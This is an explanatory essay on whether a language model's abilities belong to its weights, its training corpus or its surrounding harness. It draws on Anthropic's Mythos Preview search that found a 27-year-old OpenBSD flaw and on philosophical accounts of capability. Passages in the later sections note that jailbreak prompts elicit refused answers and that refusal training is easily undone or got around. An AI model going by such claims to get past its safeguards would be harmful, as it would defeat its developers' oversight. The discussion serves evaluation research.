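# Whether a language model's abilities belong to the model, its training data or the software around it

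## What it means to say that a language model can do something

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and research systems around such models. The strongest of these systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open and find flaws in software that experts had checked for decades. People usually report such results by saying that "the model" can do mathematics or that "AI" can find security holes, but those who study and build the systems disagree about what has the ability. Some attribute it to the trained model, others to the enormous body of human writing it learned from, and others to the whole system of model, tools and control software. This attribution affects how developers test for dangerous abilities, how forecasters judge the limits of AI, and who gets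 credit for a discovery.

### One flaw, from corpus to bug report

On 25 March 2026 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, published a fix for a flaw that let certain invalid network packets crash the kernel, the core of the system (OpenBSD, 2026). The fix took three lines of code, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, and the flaw was 27 years old. Two weeks later Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they had found it while using Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, to search for unknown flaws.

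Developers first train a model like this on a corpus, a body of text written mostly by people. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a long public document on training and safety tests, Anthropic lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. The exact mix is a trade secret. Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published all their training data, gives a sense of scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training run of the larger model used 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

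A corpus from the open web very probably includes a good deal of OpenBSD's source code, textbooks on network protocols, and decades of reports about similar mistakes in other programs, since all three are public. It can't have included a report of this flaw, because nobody had written one. Carlini and colleagues chose to hunt for unknown flaws partly for that reason. When they had the model work on Linux flaws that were already public, its output in a few cases referred to published walkthroughs. A model can't have stored a walkthrough of an unknown flaw, but separate tests are needed to find out how much else in its performance depends on stored text.

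Training turns the corpus into weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The larger version of Olmo 3 has about 32 billion of them. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Repeating this process with each new token added to the list can produce text of any length.

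At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and compares them with the token the author wrote. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Predicting the next line of a program well depends partly on how programmers usually check a number before they use it, so weights that reflect such habits predict code better than weights that don't. Training therefore favors those weights, even though nobody tells the model what a security flaw is. The result is a base model, which has so far been trained only to predict the next token. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use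 after training, so a conversation or a bug hunt doesn't change them.

The standard measure of success at this stage is perplexity. Take a text of n tokens that the model has not seen, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came, each one given everything before it. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely options. (The ordinary average of the three numbers is about 0.29, which would give the wrong answer, 3.4.) Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, which no model can reach on real text because writers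 have choices. Training minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy, which is simply the logarithm of perplexity: in the example, ln 4, or about 1.39. Nothing in the formula refers to a task. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and whether a model with low perplexity can also find a flaw in an operating system is something one has to test.

A base model continues text. If asked to find a bug, it may well write another request, because one question often follows another on web forums. Post-training, which covers all training after next-token prediction, changes this. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 first on worked examples with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores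 them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests.

It is hard to tell from outside how much each stage of training contributes to the model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic credits the first stage of training its later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with "language capabilities" and the second with making it an effective assistant. For Olmo 3, the first stage took about 47 days and post-training about nine, but computing time is a poor guide to what each stage contributed. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the middle stage of base training, and Lin points out that post-training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier. Carlini and colleagues write that they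 "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and they attribute its success to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The finished model still only outputs text, so it needs other software to open a file or run a program. This software is called a scaffold or harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the work stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the basic version as a loop of prompt, model call, action and result.

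In the OpenBSD search, the loop ran roughly as follows. Carlini and colleagues put the system and its source code in a container with no internet connection, and sent the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model's output might be a command to open a file. The scaffold ran the command and added the file's contents to the prompt. The next output might name a suspected mistake and include a small test, which the scaffold ran, adding the result to the prompt. This continued until the model produced either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that there was no bug. Each run focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. In a last run, they gave the model the finished report and asked in a new prompt whether the bug was real and interesting.

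The researchers launched about a thousand such runs for under $20,000, and these also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

People are involved again at the end, when the findings are checked. Anthropic has outside security firms reproduce many of its models' findings before it reports them to the software's maintainers, and Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard that this human review limits the pace. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009. The proportion of usable findings can be far lower elsewhere. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft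 narrowed thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Possession, origin and credit

Asking what found the flaw raises at least three questions: what can do the task now, what caused it to be able to, and who deserves credit for the result. People arguing over attribution often treat these as one question.

With people, it is easy to separate who has an ability, where it came from and who gets credit for using it. For example, we say that a surgeon at a city hospital can remove gallbladders even while she is out hiking with no instruments, because "can" here means that she would reliably succeed in suitable conditions. A stricter speaker might say that only the surgeon, the anaesthetist and a working operating theatre together can remove a gallbladder. Neither answer includes her teachers, one of whom may have hands that shake too much to operate. But her teachers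 are central to explaining how she acquired the skill, along with the textbooks and her own years of practice, while the theatre where she now works may have played no part. Credit follows neither pattern. The patient thanks her, the hospital's record lists the whole team, and if the method was new, the journal article may carry the name of a colleague who devised it and was never in the room.

For language models, a capability is what a model or system can reliably do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it on a given occasion. The OpenBSD case shows how much depends on what "reliably" and "suitable" mean. If each run counts as an attempt, the evidence is a single reported success in about a thousand attempts, but if the whole search counts as one attempt, it succeeded the only time the researchers tried it.

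The parts can also be swapped, and arguments about which part an ability belongs to start there. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty OpenBSD function and gave it to eight small or cheap models, with no tools and a single call each. One reconstructed the whole flaw, another got part of the way, and one labelled the code secure. Fort states that this did not test searching an entire operating system, because someone had already narrowed the search. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell 2026) describes a different comparison, in which the company Echo kept the surrounding framework fixed and ran three leading models on the same code. Of 121 distinct potential issues, only one was reported by all three models, and 100 were reported by just one model. It seems, then, that changing the model matters a great deal in some set-ups, while in others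 much of the difficulty lies in what the rest of the system does first.

An ability might also belong to the user. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a person can do it using the model. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) gives an example of the second. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, found and reported a real flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with the help of two free models. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with their best alternative, and it can be large even when the model would have made no progress on its own.

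To find out what can do a task, researchers can run the task with different parts of the system in place. To find out what caused the ability, they would have to train the model again without some of the text, or without reinforcement learning, and see what it can no longer do. This is expensive, but researchers have done it with smaller models.

No experiment settles who or what deserves credit for a discovery, and current practice is inconsistent. Carlini's work with Claude also led to the repair of a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. In its security advisory, FreeBSD (2026) credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The record of the code change, FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), lists only Carlini as the reporter. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Q430PMKE · linux-sctp*, a notice about some Linux networking software, credits Claude with the discovery and the company's own security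 team with the checking. None of the three credits the programmers and security researchers whose writing went into the corpus.

People get confused when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. "It learned everything it knows from people, so it can't do anything people can't" draws a conclusion about which abilities a model has from where they came from, and that step needs an argument. So does the step from "it found the flaw without help" to "nobody else deserves credit". A teacher can train a student who becomes better than she is, and she can deserve some credit for what the student does alone.

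### Three positions and what turns on them

On the model view, the capability belongs to the weights, and prompts, tools and retries are conditions under which it appears. Harding and Sharadin take this view. They identify a model with its core function, treat the scaffold as background, and propose that a model can do, roughly, whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

The corpus view holds that a model's capability is human skill that people had already written down, and that training compresses and recombines this skill without adding to it. Lin collects some of the view's slogans, including "stochastic parrots" and "the average of the internet", and thinks they are misleading as general accounts.

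On the system view, the capability belongs to the model and its scaffold together, so a claim about the model alone is incomplete. Gertler and colleagues therefore want test scores reported for a model and harness together. Fort, whose company sells a flaw-finding system, writes that "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.

Some decisions already depend on whether an ability belongs to the model, its training data or the software around it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners, for defensive work, because of what it could do in security tests. Holding back a model is more effective if the dangerous ability sits in its weights than if a good scaffold can get similar results from models that anyone can download. An evaluator who tests a model in a bare scaffold may underestimate what it can do with a better one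 that appears a month after release. If the training data matters most, a developer might reduce the danger more by leaving certain texts out. Forecasters who think of the ability as borrowed human skill will tend to expect progress to level off near the best human work, a prediction that others can check. A company deciding whose name goes on a proof, or whether to pay the people who wrote the training text, also has to decide who deserves credit, which neither a benchmark nor a retraining experiment can settle.

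## The view that abilities belong to the trained model

The main argument for the model view is that training data can affect what a model does today only through the model's current weights. If every copy of the data were destroyed, the weights would still give the same probabilities for the same input on suitable computers, so a model that could find flaws in network code could still find them. Two models with identical weights would therefore have identical capabilities, even if they were trained differently.

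The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) calls an ability "narrow" if its owner has it because of her internal constitution, so that an exact duplicate would have it too, and "wide" if it also depends on her surroundings. On the model view, capabilities are narrow. The entry reserves the word "ability" for agents, and Harding and Sharadin assume that current language models aren't agents. They don't think this matters much, since people say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and their account would apply to a model whether or not it is an agent.

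On this view, skills that a model got from people can still be its own, because people get their skills from other people too, as the surgeon did from her teachers. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, extends this comparison to how brains learn. According to predictive coding, a theory that has gained ground in neuroscience, the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input. On that theory, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". The essay calls this an oversimplification, but the case for the model view doesn't depend on the theory, since children learn much of their arithmetic from others however their brains do it.

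The essay also separates the process that shaped a mechanism from the mechanism itself. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone working out a sum is thinking about the sum. Similarly, a team at Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. Inside the model they found helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotations of those curves that compare numbers. Training on prediction can therefore produce a method for solving a problem, but it can also produce a store of answers, and anyone who holds the model view needs a way to tell which a given model has.

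### What a single success leaves open

Harding and Sharadin start from a deliberately bad test, in which a model gets one problem in one set of conditions and counts as having the ability if and only if it succeeds. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The test amounts to handing Kevin one vase and asking whether it is genuine.

Kevin might just get lucky. As an extreme case, Harding and Sharadin invent a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has one chance in ten billion of producing any particular two-token answer. It even has a tiny chance of producing the OpenBSD bug report word for word, but it would be silly to say that UNIFORM can find software flaws. An account of capabilities therefore has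 to include reliability. The more dependably a model succeeds across a range of suitable problems, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin don't set one threshold for all abilities, and they note that for hate speech a single success may be enough to cause concern.

Kevin might also fail despite having the ability, because the light is bad or something distracts him. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a given occasion). There is good reason to make the same distinction for language models. A model often does better when its prompt contains solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts known as jailbreaks get it to answer questions it normally refuses. Harding and Sharadin hold that in such cases the ability stays the same and only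 the way of eliciting it changes.

Reliability and competence together suggest a simple definition, by which a model can do something if it reliably does it under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning use roughly this definition, and that it is wrong. Kevin might sort the vases perfectly because he has already seen each one with its label and remembers the labels. Or he might be separating shabby vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. In either case he succeeds reliably but can't detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin's third requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account should explain why succeeding in these ways doesn't count as having the ability.

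Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share enough words. When the researchers wrote examples in which those rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

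These requirements have a mathematical counterpart in a measurement model that educational testers use, one of several that *Position* (2025) reviews for use with AI. It treats capability as a list of separate skills, each of which the test-taker either has or lacks. The question "3 + 4 − 1", for example, needs both addition and subtraction. Then

probability of a right answer = 1 − s with the required skills, and g without them

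where s is the chance of slipping and g the chance of getting the answer right some other way. In these terms, a slip is a failure of performance despite competence, and g covers luck, crude rules and memorized answers.

As an illustration, a model with the skills might get a question wrong 5% of the time (s = 0.05), and a model without them might get it right 20% of the time (g = 0.2). If a model has a 50% chance of having the skills before the test, a right answer raises that probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.2), or about 83%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%. But if the training data contained the question and its answer, so that even a model without the skills would get it right 95% of the time, a right answer leaves the probability at 50% and the evaluator learns nothing about the model's skills.

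Other researchers treat capability as a matter of degree. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes it as a hidden property of a system that, together with task difficulty, explains and predicts success. Neither measurement model settles what a capability belongs to, because both attribute it to whatever was tested, which could be the weights alone or the weights with their scaffold.

### What it takes to count as adding

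A traditional philosophical analysis holds that someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this for models. They define a model as able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across problems of that kind when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" X. The background conditions include the prompt, the method for picking tokens, and everything else around the weights. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for output that is best explained in this way, and don't mean that the model has a will. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later adopted the definition.

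One proposed test of whether a model is trying is to make two kinds of change to the input. If the model is trying, its output should change when the problem changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model outputs "57" after each of three prompts that contain the sum 23 + 34. The table shows what one would expect to happen next.

| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Best explanation of "57" |
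|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | A different output | Still 57 | Addition |
| An instruction to output 57 whatever the question, then the question | Still 57 | Still 57 | Repeating a number |
| An instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60, then the question | Probably a different output | Probably a different output | Picking at random |

Only the bare question produces the pattern expected if the model is adding. An evaluator can also test the rival explanations. If the model is repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number from 57 to 41 should make it output 41. Detecting random choice takes more than one trial, because there are only 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60 and the same one will sometimes come up twice.

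The test doesn't require right answers. A model that gives 56 for 23 + 34, gives 57 for 24 + 34, and goes back to 56 when only the wording of the original sum changes would count as trying to add and failing. This allows Harding and Sharadin to build the test into a procedure for evaluating models:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and collect many problems. (Testing Kevin on vases from the Yuan dynasty is useful only if these are similar enough to Ming vases.)
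2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every problem in each set of conditions.
4. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, using a test fixed in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining problems in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

Suppose a base model gets 200 sums as bare questions. It answers 120 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and in the other 70 cases it writes more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. When the prompt includes a few solved sums, it answers 180 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and doesn't attempt the other 10. The raw score rises from 60% to 90%, but if we discard the cases where the model doesn't attempt an answer, its success rate rises only from 92% to 95%. Harding and Sharadin think that solved examples often work like this, by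 getting the model to attempt the right task. They say step-by-step reasoning instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Under step 5, one good set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but nobody can try every set, so a finding that a model lacks an ability is always provisional. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if the evaluator throws out nearly all the outputs in step 4, success on the few that remain is weak evidence.

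### When memorized answers are enough

A model that repeats stored answers will go wrong on problems it hasn't seen. It therefore lacks what Harding and Sharadin call the generic ability, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a model can do something. But an employer may only care about a particular job. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who checks vases for forgeries from memory and works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. He never makes a mistake there, so the auctioneer has no reason to replace him. Kevin has a specific ability to detect forgeries in that job, although he lacks the generic one. If he had memorized every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries in general, though by an unusual method.

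Philosophers often use these words a little differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the surgeon hiking without her instruments has the general ability to operate, and in a working theatre she also has the specific ability. One proposal treats a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity, but this doesn't fit Kevin, who succeeds in his job without the general ability. His skill looks more like what the entry calls a "local" ability, one that its owner can exercise only in a narrow range of circumstances. That description seems more useful to anyone deciding where to use a model, because they need to know how narrow the range is. A model that could only recognize published flaws would be useful for checking old servers for known problems but not for finding unknown ones.

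A model might sit behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before a user can see it. Harding and Sharadin say the filtered system can't produce the harmful text but the model still can. They compare this to the case of someone who can generally break vases but can't break a particular vase while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap.

### Failing for the wrong reasons

A model's failures can also mislead. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a successful model lacks competence, but are slow to suspect that a failing model may have it. Assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence is one form of what they call anthropocentric bias,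 the unjustified use of human standards to judge models.

Some failures come from the way researchers ask the question. To find out whether a model tracks English grammar, researchers can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check which one the model gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that checking probabilities often gave better results. Asking the model also tests whether it can judge sentences explicitly, which is not what the researchers wanted to measure.

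A comparison of language models with people had a similar flaw. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen then pointed out that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When given a few examples in the prompt, models matched or beat the humans, including on sentences nested more deeply than those the humans had been tested on.

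Too little computing time can also hide an ability. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state a variable number of times before producing output. In one test, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement the model favored "jars" for the blank, and after more rounds it favored "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence were the same throughout. It would be odd to say that the model gained or lost an ability whenever the number of rounds changed, and the view that abilities belong to the trained model avoids that conclusion.

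Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the other form of the bias, which is the assumption that a model's solution to a problem can't be general if it differs from the way humans solve it. Like Harding and Sharadin, they use addition as their example. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that relies on a giant table of memorized sums is not, because its method doesn't extend to new sums.

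The human standard for judging models may overstate what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. A researcher applies a double standard by expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) goes further and questions whether researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks made for humans at all. But Millière and Rathkopf think human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, as long as nobody treats them as the definition of what to look for.

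An appeal to "ideal conditions" can excuse almost any failure if "ideal" is defined generously enough. Millière and Rathkopf report a dispute over puzzles in which letters change according to a rule. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. That may be right, but if the ability appears only when a separate program does the counting, it is no longer obvious that it belongs to the weights.

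### Hard cases for the analysis

Anyone who uses the conditional analysis therefore has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat even the software that splits text into tokens as a background condition, but they call the choice "largely conventional" and tie it to whatever evaluators hold fixed. If the model is defined differently, the ability may belong to something else. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), for instance, defines an agentic language model as a language model plus its harness.

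Harding and Sharadin also set a standard for "best explained by". The better explanation is the one that more accurately predicts what the model would output if the input were different. This works well for 23 + 34, where rival explanations soon predict different outputs. It works less well for a model that adds numbers of up to twelve digits perfectly and then goes wrong. The model may be trying to add longer numbers and failing, or it may be carrying out some other procedure that matches addition only for short ones. Testing more sums would help if the errors had a pattern. If they didn't, an evaluator would probably have to look inside the model, as Harding and Sharadin recommend when behavior doesn't settle the question.

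The test is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, nearly any rewording of a sentence changes the problem, so it is difficult to find changes that shouldn't matter. It is also unclear how much one has to reword a question before a memorized answer no longer fits it.

No behavioral test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. If the two never produced different outputs, the difference would matter to a philosopher of mind but not to someone looking for bugs. In practice, the more common problem is that evaluators run a finite number of tests, and two abilities that produce the same outputs on all of them may produce different outputs on an untested input.

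It is harder to say whether a model still has an ability after it has been trained to refuse to use it. Developers use reinforcement learning based on human preferences to make models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly leaves the harmful ability in place and makes the model less likely to try. They point out that the training changes the weights relatively little, that a little more training undoes it, and that clever prompts get around it.

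But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say that the model had lost the ability. The definition seems to imply that it still has the ability, since it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long known of similar human cases, such as a dancer who would dance well if she tried but who becomes too nervous to move at the thought of trying. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of taking it. This handles the case, but it makes having an ability depend partly on how likely the model is to act, and the analysis was meant to separate the two.

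### Explaining an ability away

Many people who doubt that models have real abilities don't dispute the definition. They argue that how models work, or how they fail, shows that they lack these abilities. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) replies to both arguments. The paper is mainly about the broader question of whether language models have minds, but much of its reply also applies to abilities.

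The argument from failure holds that a model with a capability would succeed on every kind of task for which that capability is enough, so if it fails on some of them, the capability probably doesn't explain its successes. A tutor reasons this way about a student who does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of reasoning but insist that the failure may have another explanation. For example, models used to be notoriously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor counting.

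People fail unevenly too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying "that boy is my son", because the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still answered that the surgeon was the mother even when the riddle had been rewritten so that the mother died in the crash. Some users took this as proof that models only regurgitate, though nobody takes the Ark mistake as proof that people can't reason.

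This reply is persuasive only if there is an independent way to check the excuse. Lampinen provided one by supplying the missing examples, and the models' performance rose. For the strawberry case, one could put spaces between the letters and see whether the count improves. Without such a check, the uneven failures should still lower one's confidence. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capability.

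According to the argument from mechanism, a model "just" multiplies matrices or "just" predicts the next token, so there is no need to suppose it can reason. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the mechanistic explanation competes with the explanation in terms of ability and is better. Often neither is true. An account of a person's neurons doesn't show that she can't do arithmetic, and predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. A model also predicts the next token whether its answer is right or wrong, so that description can't be used to predict which sums it will get right, whereas "it can add" can. They accept that the argument can succeed in other cases. When a model produces descriptions of its conscious experiences, the many human descriptions in its corpus may well be enough to explain them.

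Another version holds that a model has the wrong kind of past for the ability in question. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that a model might learn to represent what people think and intend as a way of predicting what they write, and that it is very hard to show that it hasn't. It's difficult to see what kind of past finding software flaws would require, since whether a packet crashes the kernel doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, or how they learned to. A model's past still matters as evidence, because an evaluator who finds the test answers in the training data has good reason to doubt that the model's score reflects an ability to solve new problems.

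## The view that abilities belong to the human text behind the model

Supporters of the corpus view think that the skill in a model's output really belongs to the people who wrote the proofs, programs and bug reports it learned from. There are four arguments for this view. People tend to conflate them, but they have different premises, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

### Convergence on the data

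After training many generative models at OpenAI, Betker (2023) reported in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that models of quite different designs behave almost identically if they are trained on the same data for long enough. Betker's examples were large image generators that produced the same images despite having different architectures. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that people who talk about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" are referring to a dataset, not a set of weights.

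There is a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. Suppose that whenever a certain phrase occurs in the corpus, the next word is "mouse" three-quarters of the time and "bird" the rest of the time. If a model gives "mouse" a probability of q and "bird" a probability of 1 − q, its average cross-entropy on the next word is

−(0.75 ln q + 0.25 ln(1 − q))

This is about 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.65 when q is 0.9, and 0.56 when q is 0.75. The last value is the minimum, which a model reaches when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Any two models that reach it must therefore give the same probabilities for this phrase, whatever their architecture.

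But the minimum only determines what a model does after phrases that are in the corpus. Two models could agree on all of those and still differ on a prompt nobody has written, and a search for unknown flaws involves many such prompts. Betker's observation suggests that models also agree on new cases, but it is one engineer's impression, and testing it would require experiments that hold the data fixed and vary everything else.

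Betker also concedes that the data isn't sufficient by itself, by limiting the claim to models with "enough weights and training time". The claim fits the first stage of training better than reinforcement learning, which doesn't train a model to match a body of text.

Even if Betker is right about convergence, the conclusion about names doesn't follow. If every large enough model trained on a certain corpus could find software flaws, the corpus would explain why they all could, but a copy of the corpus on a disk still couldn't find any. Similarly, if every student who worked through a certain textbook could then solve cubic equations, we would credit the textbook, but we would still need a student to solve an equation.

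### Print, libraries and markets

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued for some years that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*.

The argument starts from what intelligent agents do. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as they get new evidence, and set themselves new goals. Writing, print and internet search do none of this, but they pass on what such agents have found out. Markets and bureaucracies, which Farrell and colleagues call social technologies, also reorganize that information. A price, for example, sums up much about the costs and wishes of people who have never met, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details.

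Farrell and colleagues argue that training a large model produces a statistical summary of an enormous body of human text, which users can then manipulate, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. In their view, someone who gets a chatbot to write a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's outputs during post-training. They accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an agent, since human brains do, but in 2025 they judged that all existing systems were very far from having them.

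Two of the four authors, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, returned to the subject in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They call a model a coarse-graining of its corpus, meaning a simplified representation that keeps some features and discards the rest. They note that researchers with access to both the model and the corpus can trace an output back to particular source texts and their authors. Because training aims at good performance on average, they expect models to do worse in rare situations and with anything genuinely new.

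Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, adds the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with her, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in shared forms. The alphabet, for example, took repeated acts of intelligence to create, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily. Shalizi thinks models offer stored intellect because they have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture.

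This view describes well where a model's abilities come from, but it is less clear that it tells us what a model can do. The comparison with markets suggests that a model might do things that none of its sources could. Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. If large models do too, he writes, "I have no idea what those feats might be", though he adds that we may find out. Within a year, Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw that OpenBSD's developers had missed for 27 years. Programmers supplied the knowledge of network code and the researchers supplied the goal, but the model carried out the search, which a library with the same books would have left to the reader.

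The contrast between models and agents also fits a bare model better than a model in a scaffold. In the OpenBSD search, the results of the scaffold's tests affected what the model did next. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that this makes the whole system more like an agent but does not change the model itself.

### A machine with every reply written down

The suspicion that a machine's cleverness belongs to someone else is much older than language models. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

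Turing (1950) answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also rejected the complaint that machines never surprise us, saying that they surprised him all the time. He thought people missed this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier outputs.

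Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. This is close to how developers now train language models, and it makes Lovelace's objection hard to apply to these models. Nobody at Anthropic could have put knowledge of the OpenBSD flaw into Mythos Preview, because nobody there knew about the flaw.

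Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imaginary machine for which Turing's replies don't work. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite. Block imagines a large team listing all the ones in which at least one party's side is sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine works as follows:

1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
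2. The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
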